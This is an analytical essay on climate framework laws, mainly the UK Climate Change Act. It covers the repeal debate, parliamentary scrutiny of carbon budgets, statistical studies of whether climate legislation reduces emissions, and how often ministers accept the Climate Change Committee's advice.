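Defenders of framework laws can answer part of this from Lockwood's own article. He credits the Act with giving British policy a clear direction, and says that it and an EU directive were important drivers of the electricity reforms of 2010 to 2013. Subsidies for renewables gradually turned the big power companies into supporters of climate policy. By prompting a policy that paid firms, the Act helped create the kind of political lock-in that he had found lacking in 2013.

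The point about the EU also supports a certain kind of law, since EU rules came with strong enforcement and left little room for reinterpretation. Austria is good evidence that a government is bound more tightly by a law somebody else can enforce than by one it has written for itself. Its national act lapsed in practice, but an EU regulation still requires it to cut emissions outside the trading system by 48% from 2005 levels by 2030. A country that falls short must buy allowances from others, and Austria's finance minister already expects that it may have to pay.

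Lockwood's forecasts have been mixed. In *A hard Act to follow?* he thought it unlikely that Brexit would lead to an attack on climate policy, because the structural reasons for consensus remained. After the Conservatives pledged repeal in October 2025, he compared the CCC with a central bank in a piece for the University of Sussex. He cited the economist Adam Posen's view that support in civil society protects central banks "when they make a hard decision that angers politicians". Lockwood thought the Act needed the same protection, and that it would have to come from trade unions persuaded that the transition would bring good jobs and from households whose electricity bills had fallen.

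## The case that framework laws put power in the wrong hands

Unlike critics who call framework laws symbolic, two other groups think the laws have real effects but put power in the wrong hands. Politicians on the British right say the Climate Change Act ties elected governments to targets, unelected advisers and courts. Parliamentarians who scrutinise legislation have nearly the opposite worry, that statutes with little detail let ministers write the real rules later with few people checking them.

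### The pledge to repeal the UK Act

On 2 October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. The party's briefing note, *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), argues that the Act "removes democratic accountability" by handing energy policy to the Climate Change Committee (CCC), whose members do not answer for energy costs. It argues that ministers then have to make people poorer "just for the sake of meeting climate targets". The party also objects to "eco-lawfare", meaning lawsuits that delay roads, railways and runways. It would abolish the CCC and replace the Act with an energy strategy that puts cheap energy first, but it would stay in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty.

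In the BBC's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation*, Badenoch said earlier Conservative governments had "tried to make Labour's climate laws work" without success. Theresa May, whose government raised the target to net zero in 2019, called the pledge to scrap the legislation a "retrograde step".

Reform UK, the populist party then leading the polls, would go further. In February 2026 its deputy leader, Richard Tice, called for "a great repeal Bill that ditches daft regulations: scrap net zero", according to the Morning Star's *Reform ‘declares war’ on workers* (2026). An LSE brief, *Reform UK approach to climate change in local councils* (2026), quotes Tice's earlier phrase "extreme cult of Net Zero" and reports that seven of the ten councils Reform had run since May 2025 had scrapped their emissions targets. Councils have no statutory duty on net zero, so a new majority could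 vote the targets away.

Tice objects mostly to the goal and its cost. The Conservatives also object to who makes the decisions, which is the objection that applies to framework laws in general.

### Who decides under the Act

Defenders reply that the Act leaves the choice of measures to ministers. The Conservatives' main example of a measure the Act forced on ministers is the "boiler tax", a scheme that fines boiler manufacturers for selling too few heat pumps. But a Conservative government announced the scheme and then delayed it, and Labour brought it into force in 2025. Either government could have cut emissions some other way.

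Defenders also say that the CCC only advises and that both Houses of Parliament must approve each budget, as the British think tank Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit explains in its *Analysis*. Section 10 of the Act requires ministers and the CCC to consider the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty. The Conservatives themselves once wanted a stronger committee.

This is legally correct, but it understates how much the Act constrains ministers in practice. Governments adopted the CCC's recommended level for each of the first six budgets, according to *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Environmental Audit Committee. The CCC therefore has more influence than the word "advisory" suggests. A minister who scraps the heat pump scheme still has to cut emissions by the same amount elsewhere. A government elected in 2029 will inherit budgets running to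 2042, and it cannot revoke them without changing the Act.

The Conservatives are right that the Act constrains a government that would rather do less, as its supporters intended. They have a weaker case for blaming the CCC, because the legal obligation comes from budgets that ministers proposed and Parliament approved.

### The claims about cost, industry and courts

British energy is expensive, as the Conservatives say. Their note cites government figures showing that industrial users paid more in 2024 than in any other country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The BBC ranks British household electricity prices fourth highest compared with EU countries. But the note does not show how much the Act contributes to these high prices. Jim Watson of University College London told Carbon Brief that climate policies add costs, but that high gas prices were the "main driver" of recent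 bills.

Some Conservatives also say that the CCC's plans would cost £319 billion over 15 years. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, an LSE commentary, traces the figure to the CCC's own yearly estimates. The sum seems to stop in 2040, just before the yearly savings on fossil fuels overtake the yearly costs. Extending it to 2050 lowers the total to £108 billion. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, puts the total at £116 billion between 2025 and 2050, or about £4.5 billion a year.

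Ward also overstates his case. He says the evidence does not support Badenoch's claim that the target leads to higher costs, but £116 billion is a net cost, and total savings do not overtake total costs until about 2055. He also compares the £116 billion with the watchdog's estimate that climate change could leave the British economy 7.8% smaller by the early 2070s. That damage depends on global emissions, and Ward himself puts the UK's share at less than 1%. The comparison is a good argument for every country to cut emissions, but it does not measure what repeal would cost Britain.

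The party has a fair point about how industrial emissions are counted. Carbon budgets count emissions from within the UK, so if a chemical plant closes and its customers switch to imports, the UK appears to have made progress. The Conservative note gives no estimate of how often this has happened. Ward replies that the economy grew by 82.8% between 1990 and 2024 while emissions fell by 54.2%, but an economy can grow while it imports more of its chemicals.

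The claim about litigation is the weakest. The Conservative Party cites three cases, over the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and the national roads programme. The articles in its footnotes report that the HS2 and roads challenges failed and that the Supreme Court lifted the block on Heathrow. A failed lawsuit can still cause delay, as Heathrow's did, but the party gives no source for its statement that such cases have cost taxpayers "millions". It also omits better evidence for its argument, the two High Court rulings against Conservative ministers' plans for meeting the carbon budgets.

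The party is probably right that the Paris Agreement does not require targets in domestic law, since many countries have not legislated their net-zero goals. But Estelle Dehon, a climate barrister, told Carbon Brief that repealing the Act without replacing it with similar commitments would breach the UK's obligations under the climate treaties. The UK has pledged cuts for 2030 and 2035 under the Paris Agreement, and the Conservative note does not explain how a strategy without targets would deliver them.

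### Thin statutes and free ministers

Parliament's approval of the targets answers this objection only to the extent that MPs scrutinise them. Philip Dunne, a Conservative MP, chaired the Environmental Audit Committee when he wrote *How should Parliament handle the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2024) for the Hansard Society blog. He recalls that a Commons committee debated the sixth carbon budget for 17 minutes in 2021, and that MPs approved it without a vote count.

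Two House of Lords committees had made a broader complaint about delegated rules in reports published on 24 November 2021. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat* (2021) lists the Medicines and Medical Devices Bill among recent skeleton bills, and critics have said much the same of Canada's AI bill. Although the committee accepted that Parliament could not function without delegated rules, and that faster change, including new technology, had strained the slow process of passing Acts, it objected to ministers using these rules to make major policy choices. Brexit and the pandemic had made this more common, but the committee thought the underlying cause was a "general strategic shift" by government.

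Elizabeth Gardiner, then the government's chief legislative drafter, told the committee that there are sometimes practical or political reasons to introduce a bill before officials have been able to work out the detailed policy. The committee answered that such a bill "must always be premature". That judgement seems too strict where the facts really are still changing.

Ministers can also leave matters to guidance, most of which never goes before Parliament. During the first Covid lockdown, official guidance told people to exercise only once a day, although the regulations contained no such limit. In 2021 one set of pandemic regulations left the meaning of "critical worker" to guidance.

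### How a statutory instrument becomes law

The parent Act determines which procedure a statutory instrument follows.

Carbon budgets go through the affirmative procedure, in which a minister lays a draft before both Houses. In the Commons it usually goes to a Delegated Legislation Committee, a small group of MPs who can debate it for up to 90 minutes. The whole House then votes, normally without further debate, and the Lords consider it separately. The draft becomes law only if both Houses approve it.

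Under the negative procedure, the minister signs the instrument and then lays it before Parliament, normally at least 21 days before it takes effect. It stays in force unless either House votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. A member who objects has to put down a motion and then find time to debate it, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable.

Under either procedure, members can almost never amend the text, so an MP who dislikes one clause must accept it or vote down the whole instrument, which rarely happens. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee counted only six government defeats on such instruments in the Lords since 1968. After two of them, over tax credits in 2015, the government commissioned a review, which recommended letting the Commons override the Lords on statutory instruments. Ministers did not adopt the recommendation but said they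 were prepared to act if the Lords defeated the government this way again.

The committee wanted governments to use skeleton bills only in exceptional circumstances and to justify each one fully. For rules made under these bills, it suggested a "super-affirmative" procedure, in which committees see an early draft and can propose amendments before the minister lays the final version.

### More scrutiny for the seventh carbon budget

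MPs have since won part of this for carbon budgets. In September 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complained that Parliament had barely examined them. Dunne's committee proposed that ministers publish a draft delivery plan at least three months before the vote and then hold a full day's debate in the Commons chamber. Sunak's government agreed, but it lost power in 2024.

The Labour government invited the committee to examine the seventh carbon budget early, but said it would publish the delivery plan only after the vote. In March 2026 the Environmental Audit Committee repeated most of the earlier proposals and warned that Parliament must not become a "rubber stamp". It asked for a draft framework of policies, three months of scrutiny, at least half a day's debate in the chamber and a yearly statement by a minister.

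Ministers agreed in June to the debate and the yearly statement. Beyond the Vote's *1st Special Report* (2026), which summarises their response, also lists the three months as a concession, but the Commons voted on the order on 24 June, 22 days after ministers laid it. In *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget*, Cooper (2026) reports that MPs were to get half a day for the debate. Westminster Brief (2026), which reproduces the opening of the debate, shows that they had to consider two other climate instruments at the same time.

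Half a day is far better than 17 minutes, but MPs were still voting on a single figure, 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, which they could not amend. They had an impact assessment of costs and benefits but no plan. The government argued that the Act calls for the plan after the budget, and that policy for a period starting twelve years later takes time to develop. That is a good reason not to publish finished policies, but the committee had asked only for a draft framework, which the previous government had said would not be unduly burdensome to publish.

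### A design that would answer both objections

Both sets of critics object that Parliament votes before it knows what the law will lead to. Years after MPs approve an emissions target or a new power, a minister can say that meeting the target requires fines for boiler manufacturers, or use the power in a way that few MPs expected.

The Conservative remedy would ease the first problem and worsen the second. Ministers can write and rewrite an energy strategy without a vote. The party says repeal would return power to elected politicians, but most of it would go to the government, and MPs would lose the CCC's yearly report and their vote on each budget. Putting more detail in the Act, as the Lords committee prefers, has the opposite drawback, because a future government would need a new Act to change that detail.

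A better design would have MPs vote on a target together with an outline of the main measures and their likely costs. The statute itself would specify who it applies to, their main duties and the maximum penalties. Delegated rules that involve real policy choices would go through the super-affirmative procedure, while technical updates could use a faster procedure. The adviser would publish its view, and ministers would decide and give reasons, as in the UK.

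Elected governments would also need a way to reopen a target, perhaps after each general election, with the adviser's published advice and a vote in parliament. This is the hardest part to get right, because investors will trust a target less if every new government can change it. The UK Act allows a budget to be amended only on narrow grounds, and a looser rule would give voters more control but weaken the commitment the Act was meant to provide.

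Examining delegated rules properly takes time, and the Lords committee admitted that Parliament would need more capacity to do it. Three months of extra scrutiny hardly matters for a carbon budget that begins in 2038, but it could matter a good deal for a rule about a product that its makers update every few months.

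## Do emissions fall because of climate laws?

Better procedure matters most if it cuts emissions, and the LSE interviews could not show whether framework laws do that. Three large statistical studies, comparing many countries over many years, find that climate policy has cut emissions, but their estimates of the total reduction differ by a factor of more than ten. None measures the effect of framework laws separately.

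### Counting laws in 133 countries

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, counted 1,092 laws on cutting emissions in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They used the LSE's Climate Change Laws of the World database and defined "law" broadly. Only about 40% of the database's entries are acts of parliament. The rest are executive orders or government policies of similar weight, such as parts of China's five-year plans.

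They measured results by emissions intensity, meaning emissions per unit of economic output, to reduce the influence of a country's size and economic performance. A country's intensity can fall while its emissions rise, as has happened in China. For each country and year they counted the laws up to three years old and the older ones, then estimated an equation that in simplified form reads:

ln(CO₂ ÷ GDP) = −0.0078 × recent laws − 0.0179 × older laws + controls + country effect + year effect

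The country effect removes whatever stays constant about a country, such as how windy it is, and the year effect removes whatever changes everywhere at once, such as the falling price of solar panels. The controls account for income, the business cycle, the weather, imports, the size of the service sector and the rule of law. The remaining variation shows whether a country's intensity falls faster than other countries' as its stock of laws grows.

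Each law is associated with CO2 intensity that is 0.78% lower during its first three years and 1.79% lower after that. The equation uses logarithms, so the effects of several laws multiply. A country with five laws more than three years old would have an intensity 1 − exp(−5 × 0.0179), or about 8.6%, below what it would have had with none. For other greenhouse gases, which come mainly from farming and land use, the researchers found no clear effect in the first three years and an intensity 0.65% lower per law after that.

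Acts of parliament account for nearly all of this. An act is associated with a cut of about 1.2% in the early years and 2.5% later, while executive orders show no significant effect. Eskander and Fankhauser had suspected this because many of the executive policies are mainly aspirational. The rule of law also matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, a law is associated with a long-term cut of 2.43% in a country that scores 0.9, against 0.27% in one that scores 0.1. Both findings fit the view that binding statutes matter, but developing countries rely more on policy documents than on acts, so some of the gap between acts and orders may reflect differences between types of country.

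From these figures, the researchers calculated that climate laws cut global CO2 emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, about 15% of what they would otherwise have been. Over the whole period the reduction was 38 billion tonnes, roughly one year of global emissions. Fankhauser wrote in a blog post of the same title that he had hoped to tell "a bit of a good news story" and that the results were "mixed".

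The result holds for emissions per head, and when EU laws are left out of member states' totals. It is less stable when rich and poorer countries are analysed separately. The long-term effect of a law is then 0.83% in members of the EU and the OECD and 0.97% elsewhere, about half the combined figure of 1.79%. The combined figure would normally lie between the other two. It is probably higher because rich countries passed more laws and also cut their intensity faster for other reasons, and an equation with a single set of year effects counts those faster cuts as an effect of the laws. At the rich-country rate, five older laws would lower intensity by about 4.1% rather than 8.6%.

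### Counting policies in 43 countries

*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar equation to newer and more detailed data. The data cover 3,917 policies that 37 OECD countries and six large emerging economies adopted between 2000 and 2022. These 43 countries produce about four fifths of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels. Each policy is associated with a 0.055% lower intensity (a coefficient of 0.000554). A country with 100 policies would therefore have an intensity about 5.4% lower than without them (1 − exp(−100 × 0.000554)).

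The coefficient for one law in Eskander and Fankhauser's study is 32 times the coefficient for one policy in the study by Arvanitopoulos and colleagues, who warn that the two are not directly comparable. Eskander and Fankhauser counted laws, and a single law may contain a carbon tax, a subsidy and a reporting rule. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues used an International Energy Agency (IEA) database that lists individual measures, including information campaigns and voluntary schemes. The average country had about four laws at any time in the older study and about 39 policies in the newer one. The difference in units explains only part of the gap, since the 43 countries in the newer study are also mostly rich, and the older study found a much smaller effect in rich countries.

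A count also treats a carbon tax of €1 per tonne and one of €100 as equal. The researchers respond that countries with more policies tend to have stricter ones. The number of policies has a 71% correlation with an OECD index of strictness, and using the index instead gives similar results. So the 0.055% is best read as the effect of a growing and tightening set of policies, rather than of adding one minor measure such as an information leaflet.

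### Targets, ministries and advisers

Arvanitopoulos and colleagues studied a question closer to framework laws, whether long-term targets make policies work better. They compared absolute targets, which require a cut from the emissions of a past year such as 1990, with relative targets, which require a cut from forecast emissions or in emissions per unit of output. Policies were associated with larger reductions in countries that had either kind of target, and the effect was stronger for absolute targets. They estimate that each policy is associated with a cut of about 0.154% in countries with an absolute target and 0.077% in countries with a relative one, or about 14% and 7% for 100 policies.

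A relative target can be weak even when the percentage sounds large. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes and forecasts 150 million for 2030. A target of 30% below the forecast would let emissions rise to 105 million, and a higher forecast would let them rise further. This can undercut a framework law. Mexico passed one early, in 2012, but adopted relative targets, and its progress on emissions was fairly slow. Mexico also has a strong fossil fuel industry, which could have slowed progress under any target. Countries with relative targets supply only 5% of the observations.

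The more serious problem is that the targets may not come from framework laws. The researchers took them from UN records and Climate Action Tracker, which follows countries' pledges, and most of the absolute targets use the Kyoto Protocol's 1990 baseline. A country could therefore count as having an absolute target because it had ratified a treaty, without passing a framework law. Governments that accept such targets may also be the ones already prepared to cut emissions. The researchers give a similar warning about their finding that policies did more in IEA member countries, since membership may partly reflect an existing commitment.

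Advisory bodies like the UK's CCC existed in only 11.1% of the observations, and net-zero targets in only 12.5%, which was too few to test the effect of either separately from other factors.

A dedicated energy or climate ministry may help reduce emissions, but the estimates by Arvanitopoulos and colleagues do not show that it makes policies more effective, although they say it does. Countries with such a ministry had about 4.6% lower emissions intensity to begin with, but each further policy was associated with a cut of only 0.025%, compared with 0.110% elsewhere. The advantage disappears at around 56 policies.

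The researchers accept that their method cannot establish cause. But they found a slightly larger effect when they compared emissions with the number of policies three years earlier, which makes it less likely that falling emissions simply led governments to adopt more policies. They estimate a total reduction of 27.5 billion tonnes over the whole period, including 3.1 billion in 2022.

### Looking for sudden drops

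Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, first looked for sudden drops in emissions and then asked which policies might explain them. Their algorithm compared emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries with those of a control group, allowing for income, population, weather and each country's trend. It could detect a drop in any country in any year.

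The algorithm found 69 large drops in emissions between 2000 and 2020, averaging 19.4%. The researchers searched an OECD database of about 1,500 new or tightened policies and found at least one within about two years of 63 of the drops. Around 70% of those 63 matched two or more policies. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs went with cuts of about 32% when combined with other policies, but only 13% alone. Taxes, including carbon taxes and emissions trading, worked about as well or better alone. In richer countries, pricing did particularly well in industry, while heating and transport usually needed several measures together.

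Stechemesser and colleagues estimate that these policies cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes, a small fraction of the 27.5 billion that Arvanitopoulos and colleagues found for a similar group of countries and years. Stechemesser and colleagues' method misses gradual change, because the algorithm could detect a drop only if it reached a threshold of between 4.5% and 13%. But a sudden fall that other countries did not share, just after a new tax, is better evidence that policy cut emissions than a slow decline as policies accumulate. The larger estimate probably includes some reductions that would have happened anyway.

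The study compares taxes, subsidies, bans, standards and labels. It does not include framework laws, and its method would suit them badly. A carbon tax raises a power company's costs on a known date, whereas a framework law works through years of budgets, plans and later decisions. If a framework law had led a government to adopt a tax that then cut emissions, the cut would appear in the study as an effect of the tax.

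### Why the numbers cannot isolate framework laws

Eskander and Fankhauser give the UK's Climate Change Act the same weight as Brazil's biodiesel mandate and Sweden's carbon tax. The average effect they estimate could therefore come entirely from instrument laws, or framework laws could have a larger effect than the average. Their result for acts of parliament does little to separate the two, since parliaments pass carbon taxes too. They say that three out of four countries have an overarching framework law, but they count documents such as Ethiopia's Growth and Transformation Plan, so their category is far broader than the definition of a framework statute used here.

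Adding framework laws to the equation as a separate variable would not solve this. Suppose a framework law leads a government to adopt ten instruments it would otherwise have avoided, and those instruments cut emissions by 5%. If the equation also includes the instruments, the 5% would be attributed to them and the law's estimated effect would be zero. Leaving the instruments out could overstate the law's effect, because a government keen on climate policy might have adopted all ten without it.

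The database also lacks a full history of each law, because a new entry replaces the old one when a country amends or repeals it. For example, the entry for Australia's 2014 repeal of its Clean Energy Act replaced the entry for the Act. Eskander and Fankhauser therefore could not use such reversals to check whether emissions rose again.

### How much the UK's Act contributed

The UK's emissions peaked in the early 1970s and were clearly falling before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, so the Act cannot explain the whole decline. Its supporters connect the two because the UK has the oldest of the detailed framework laws and one of the largest falls in emissions. Diski and Collington put the fall since 1990 at 49% within the UK's borders, or 36% when emissions from goods Britons buy from abroad are included.

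The switch from coal to gas explains much of the early decline in UK emissions. *Institutions for effective climate policymaking* (Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother, 2023) describes how the Thatcher government defeated the miners' strike of 1984–85, withdrew support from the coal industry and privatised electricity. The privatised companies chose gas because it was cheaper. Coal's share of electricity fell from 65% to 33% by 2000, while gas rose from 1% to 30%. Official forecasts had been for carbon emissions to rise by 20% over the decade, but by 2000 the UK's emissions were 13% below 1990 levels.

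These events also helped produce the Act, because ministers learned that cutting emissions could be cheap. Gransaull and colleagues, like Lockwood, point to the weakness of the coal industry, which they think was necessary for strong climate legislation. If they are right, a simple comparison will overstate the effect of the UK's law, because a weak coal industry made emissions easier to cut and the law easier to pass.

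Labour's voluntary Climate Change Programme, whose slow progress led to the Act, may have worked better than its reputation suggests. Lépissier and Mildenberger estimated in 2021 that the programme had cut CO2 emissions per head by 2005 to 9.8% below what they would otherwise have been, according to Bonnet, Hessel and Kadonoff (2026), who set out to reproduce the study. The 2021 study used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries that stands in for a UK without the programme. A government can evidently cut emissions without a legal duty, even if it misses its target.

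In its 2016 report *Meeting Carbon Budgets*, the CCC, then called the Committee on Climate Change, examined the causes of the UK's emissions cuts sector by sector. The table draws on that report.

| Sector | Change in emissions, 1990–2015 | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Down 50% | Switch to gas in the 1990s, renewables under an EU directive, EU air-quality rules that discouraged coal |
| Industry | Down 49% | Globalisation of industrial production |
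| Waste | Down 74% | A landfill tax that met EU obligations |
| Buildings | Down 17% | UK building and boiler regulations, EU product standards |
| Transport | Roughly flat | More efficient cars under EU rules, offset by more driving |

This analysis is the basis for the committee's estimate that policies agreed at EU level account for around 40% of the cuts. Britain had helped to write many of those policies, so the estimate doesn't mean that Brussels imposed the cuts. The committee attributed the other 60% to fuel prices, industrial change and the UK's own policies, and gave no separate figure for the Climate Change Act.

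The Act most plausibly reduced emissions in the power sector after 2008. The Committee on Climate Change's *Good progress in reducing UK emissions will not continue without urgent action* (2016) reported that emissions had fallen by an average of 4.5% a year over three years, almost entirely because of electricity generation. In 2013 the government introduced a carbon price floor, which added a UK charge to the carbon price that power companies already paid under the EU's trading system. Coal use in British power stations fell by 24% after 2014, while it rose by 3% across the EU. Stechemesser and colleagues detected sharp drops in emissions in 2015 and 2016, although they note that the floor came with subsidies for renewables, stricter pollution standards and an announced end to coal power.

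There is strong evidence that the price floor cut emissions, but weaker evidence that the Act produced the price floor. Gransaull and colleagues say the CCC's recommendations played a key role in the electricity reforms that introduced it. Diski and Collington associate the price floor with the Treasury, whose influence over climate policy has no basis in the Act. Gransaull and colleagues also compare the UK with Germany, which had no national framework law until 2019 and still got 28% of its electricity from coal that year, against 2% in the UK. But they attribute much of that difference to the power of Germany's coal industry, which would have obstructed a framework law as well as a coal phase-out.

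The carbon budgets themselves probably did little to close coal plants. While the UK belonged to the EU's trading system, the official account used the UK's share of the EU cap instead of actual emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Closing a coal plant therefore brought ministers no nearer to meeting a carbon budget, even though nearly all the progress was happening in electricity. Any pressure from the Act must have come by another route, such as the 2050 target or the CCC's advice, which did consider actual emissions.

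The early budgets were also loose. The third, for 2018 to 2022, implied emissions 37% below 1990 levels by 2020, and actual emissions were already 38% below by 2015, though differences in accounting make the comparison rough. The UK met its first three budgets comfortably. Someone who helped design the Act told Diski and Collington that these budgets were "basically pointless" because the government had set such unambitious limits. Meeting an easy limit shows little about whether the law can force a government to do something difficult. The later budgets, for which ministers have lacked adequate plans, are a better test.

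The student thesis *Climate Change Act Impact Evaluation* applied the synthetic control method to the 2008 Act and found an effect on transport emissions but none on total CO2. The transport result is surprising because the CCC credited EU standards with the improvement in cars. The result for total CO2 does not prove that the Act failed, since a modest effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations when only one country is studied, but it does suggest that any effect was too small to be obvious.

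### What study would settle the question

A convincing study would compare emissions in each country after it passed a framework law with emissions in similar countries that had not yet passed one. The spread of these laws since 2008 makes this possible. Researchers would need to sort the laws by content, because a statute with carbon budgets and an independent adviser should do more than one that only requires a report. They would also need to check that emissions in the compared countries had followed similar paths beforehand. Otherwise, coal's earlier decline would make the UK's law look more effective than it was.

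Comparing EU members with one another would remove much of the effect of EU rules. Denmark replaced a weak act with a strong one in 2020, as Austria's sectoral limits ran out, so researchers could check whether emissions cuts sped up in Denmark and slowed in Austria. The pandemic and the energy crisis that followed will make those years hard to interpret.

The study should track both the policy instruments governments adopted and the resulting emissions. If countries with a framework law then passed stricter taxes and standards than comparable countries without one, and their emissions fell, that would support the LSE group's account. If the number of reports grew but the number of instruments did not, the sceptics would have the better case.

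Timing would still be a problem, because strong framework laws tend to pass when voters are paying attention to the climate, and that attention might have led to new taxes and subsidies even without the law. The most useful cases would be bills that failed or stalled for unrelated reasons, such as an early election. There may be too few of these for a firm statistical answer. Researchers would then have to trace individual policies through government records to see whether officials adopted them because of the law.

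An easier test is possible now, because Stechemesser and colleagues have published their data and the LSE's database gives the dates of framework laws. Researchers could check whether the 69 sudden drops were more common in countries that already had such a law. A positive result would still leave the timing problem. If the drops were no more common there, it would be hard to argue that framework laws have often led to large, rapid cuts.

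## Do governments follow their statutory advisers and deliver their plans?

Researchers cannot yet statistically isolate the effect of framework laws on emissions, but they can use written records to study an earlier step in the process. UK ministers must respond in writing to the yearly reports of the Climate Change Committee (CCC), so researchers can count how often ministers agreed with its advice and check whether the policies they adopted would together meet the targets.

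### The yearly exchange

The committee's report contains recommendations for particular departments. In 2025 it made 43 to the UK government, according to the UK Government's *Progress in reducing emissions*. A separate report that year on adaptation to climate change contained 59 more, and ministers responded to each in the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report*.

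A lead department coordinates the reply and circulates it around Whitehall, where any other department can object to a change in current policy. Officials told Dudley (2023), for the doctoral thesis *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020*, that three months was too short to work out what a new proposal would involve, so they refused many proposals or answered them vaguely the first time. Some replies have taken much longer than three months. The reply to the 2022 report came out on 30 March 2023 (UK Government, 2023).

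The duty to reply is a process duty, and ministers can satisfy it by saying no.

### How often ministers agreed

Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, matched 592 of the 700 recommendations in the CCC's progress reports from 2009 to 2020 with the government's replies. They excluded 81 recommendations on adaptation because ministers had no duty to answer that advice until 2015, and 27 on mitigation, or cutting emissions, because the CCC had repeated them word for word within its 2020 report.

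They sorted the replies by what ministers had written. A partial acceptance might endorse the general idea but not the details, or credit another body for it. A non-committal reply promised to think about the recommendation, or agreed with one half and refused the other. Rejections included replies claiming that existing policy already did the job, and replies that avoided the point. In 2019, for example, the CCC asked for contingency plans in case low-carbon power projects fell through. The government replied with a page about its existing schemes, which mentioned a construction milestone at the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant.

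| Reply | Mitigation, 2009–2020 | Adaptation, 2015–2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 105 (22%) | 29 (27%) | 134 (23%) |
| of these, in full | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Non-committal | 153 (32%) | 26 (24%) | 179 (30%) |
| Rejected | 226 (47%) | 53 (49%) | 279 (47%) |
| of these, in full | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| All replies | 484 | 108 | 592 |

According to the counts in Dudley's thesis, which the table uses, ministers accepted advice in full in 12 of 592 replies, or 2%. The Tyndall Centre's summary of this research, *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*, correctly gives 2% as the share of all recommendations. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre on climate and society, also summarises this research but gives 2% as the share of accepted recommendations. The correct figure for that share is 9%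 (12 of 134).

Ministers accepted 29 of the committee's 67 mitigation recommendations between 2009 and 2011 (43%), and 76 of 417 after that (18%). A founding member of the committee called the early years a "honeymoon period" that ended after it gave its advice on the fourth carbon budget. But the committee also went from making about 22 mitigation recommendations a year in the first period to about 46 in the second, while the number ministers accepted each year fell only from about ten to about eight. The lower acceptance rate could therefore reflect a limit on how many new climate commitments the government could take on each year, rather than a change in its view of the committee.

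The advice also became harder to accept. *Advising national climate policy makers* (Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni, 2022) reports that the committee's recommendations came to include more specific targets and to challenge existing policy more often. The committee had started with power stations and moved on to buildings, where the costs fall directly on households.

### Which advice did better

Dudley and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a recommendation was associated with the reply, holding the others constant. Mitigation advice that cut across sectors had 4.4 times the odds of acceptance. The researchers describe this as "over four times more likely", which is an overstatement because odds are not probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 4.4 would raise a 20% chance of acceptance to about 53%. Including a delivery target, such as a number or a deadline, would lower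 a 20% chance to about 9%. Advice about buildings was also less likely to be accepted, and departments without formal responsibility for climate policy were more likely to refuse.

Repeated advice on adaptation had about 4.5 times the odds of acceptance, though this estimate rests on only 29 acceptances. The researchers found no clear effect of repetition for mitigation. Interviewees thought persistence helped in both fields, because evidence accumulates, officials get more time, and a more sympathetic minister may arrive.

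Officials and committee members told Dudley that cross-sectoral advice was easier to accept because it was vaguer and constrained the government less. They also said that targets made it easier to hold ministers to account, so refusing a target was safer than accepting it and missing it. If so, ministers agreed most readily to the advice that committed them to least, and an adviser could raise its acceptance rate by giving vaguer, less useful advice. CAST sensibly recommends that advisers make short, clear and direct recommendations, which make it easier to see afterwards whether a government did what it said.

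The measured features of the wording accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in replies on mitigation. Interviewees put more weight on money, party politics and industry support.

### What a written yes is worth

Written acceptance can overstate the committee's influence. In 2009 it recommended reforming the electricity market and the government agreed, but one official told Dudley that the reform would have happened anyway because ministers, the energy regulator and the National Grid all wanted it. Accepted advice can also lead to little action. In 2019 ministers partly accepted advice to build adaptation into a new system of farm payments. Baroness Brown, who chaired the CCC's adaptation committee, said in 2023 that she was seeing "the right words" but not yet the policy measures.

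The count can also understate influence, as it does with new homes. In 2006 the government promised that all new homes would be zero-carbon from 2016, and in 2014 and 2015 the CCC urged it not to weaken the standard. Ministers rejected the advice, and the chancellor scrapped the standard in 2015. In March 2026 a later government made regulations requiring new buildings in England and Wales to have low-carbon heating, which come into force in 2027 with a further year's transition. The study records the CCC's advice as a failure, and for at least a decade it was, as builders put gas boilers into many new houses. But the CCC's position eventually prevailed, and nobody can say how much its persistence contributed.

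Much of the influence interviewees described would never appear in a formal reply. Officials quoted the committee when bidding for Treasury money, and campaigners and companies used its analysis. The committee also made some recommendations because it thought they were right, even though it expected the government to reject them, such as those on diet and flying. So although the 23% is a fair measure of how often ministers publicly agreed, it doesn't show well what the committee changed.

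### Distant budgets and present measures

Ministers treat the Climate Change Committee's advice on carbon budgets very differently. In February 2025 the committee recommended cutting emissions to 87% below 1990 levels by 2040, as Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025) reports. The government endorsed the matching budget for 2038 to 2042 on 2 June 2026, with "remarkably little fanfare" according to Dods Political Intelligence's *No Deviation on Net Zero*. On 24 June, the day the Commons approved the budget, the committee laid its yearly progress report before Parliament. *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) opens by warning that the government "is not moving fast enough".

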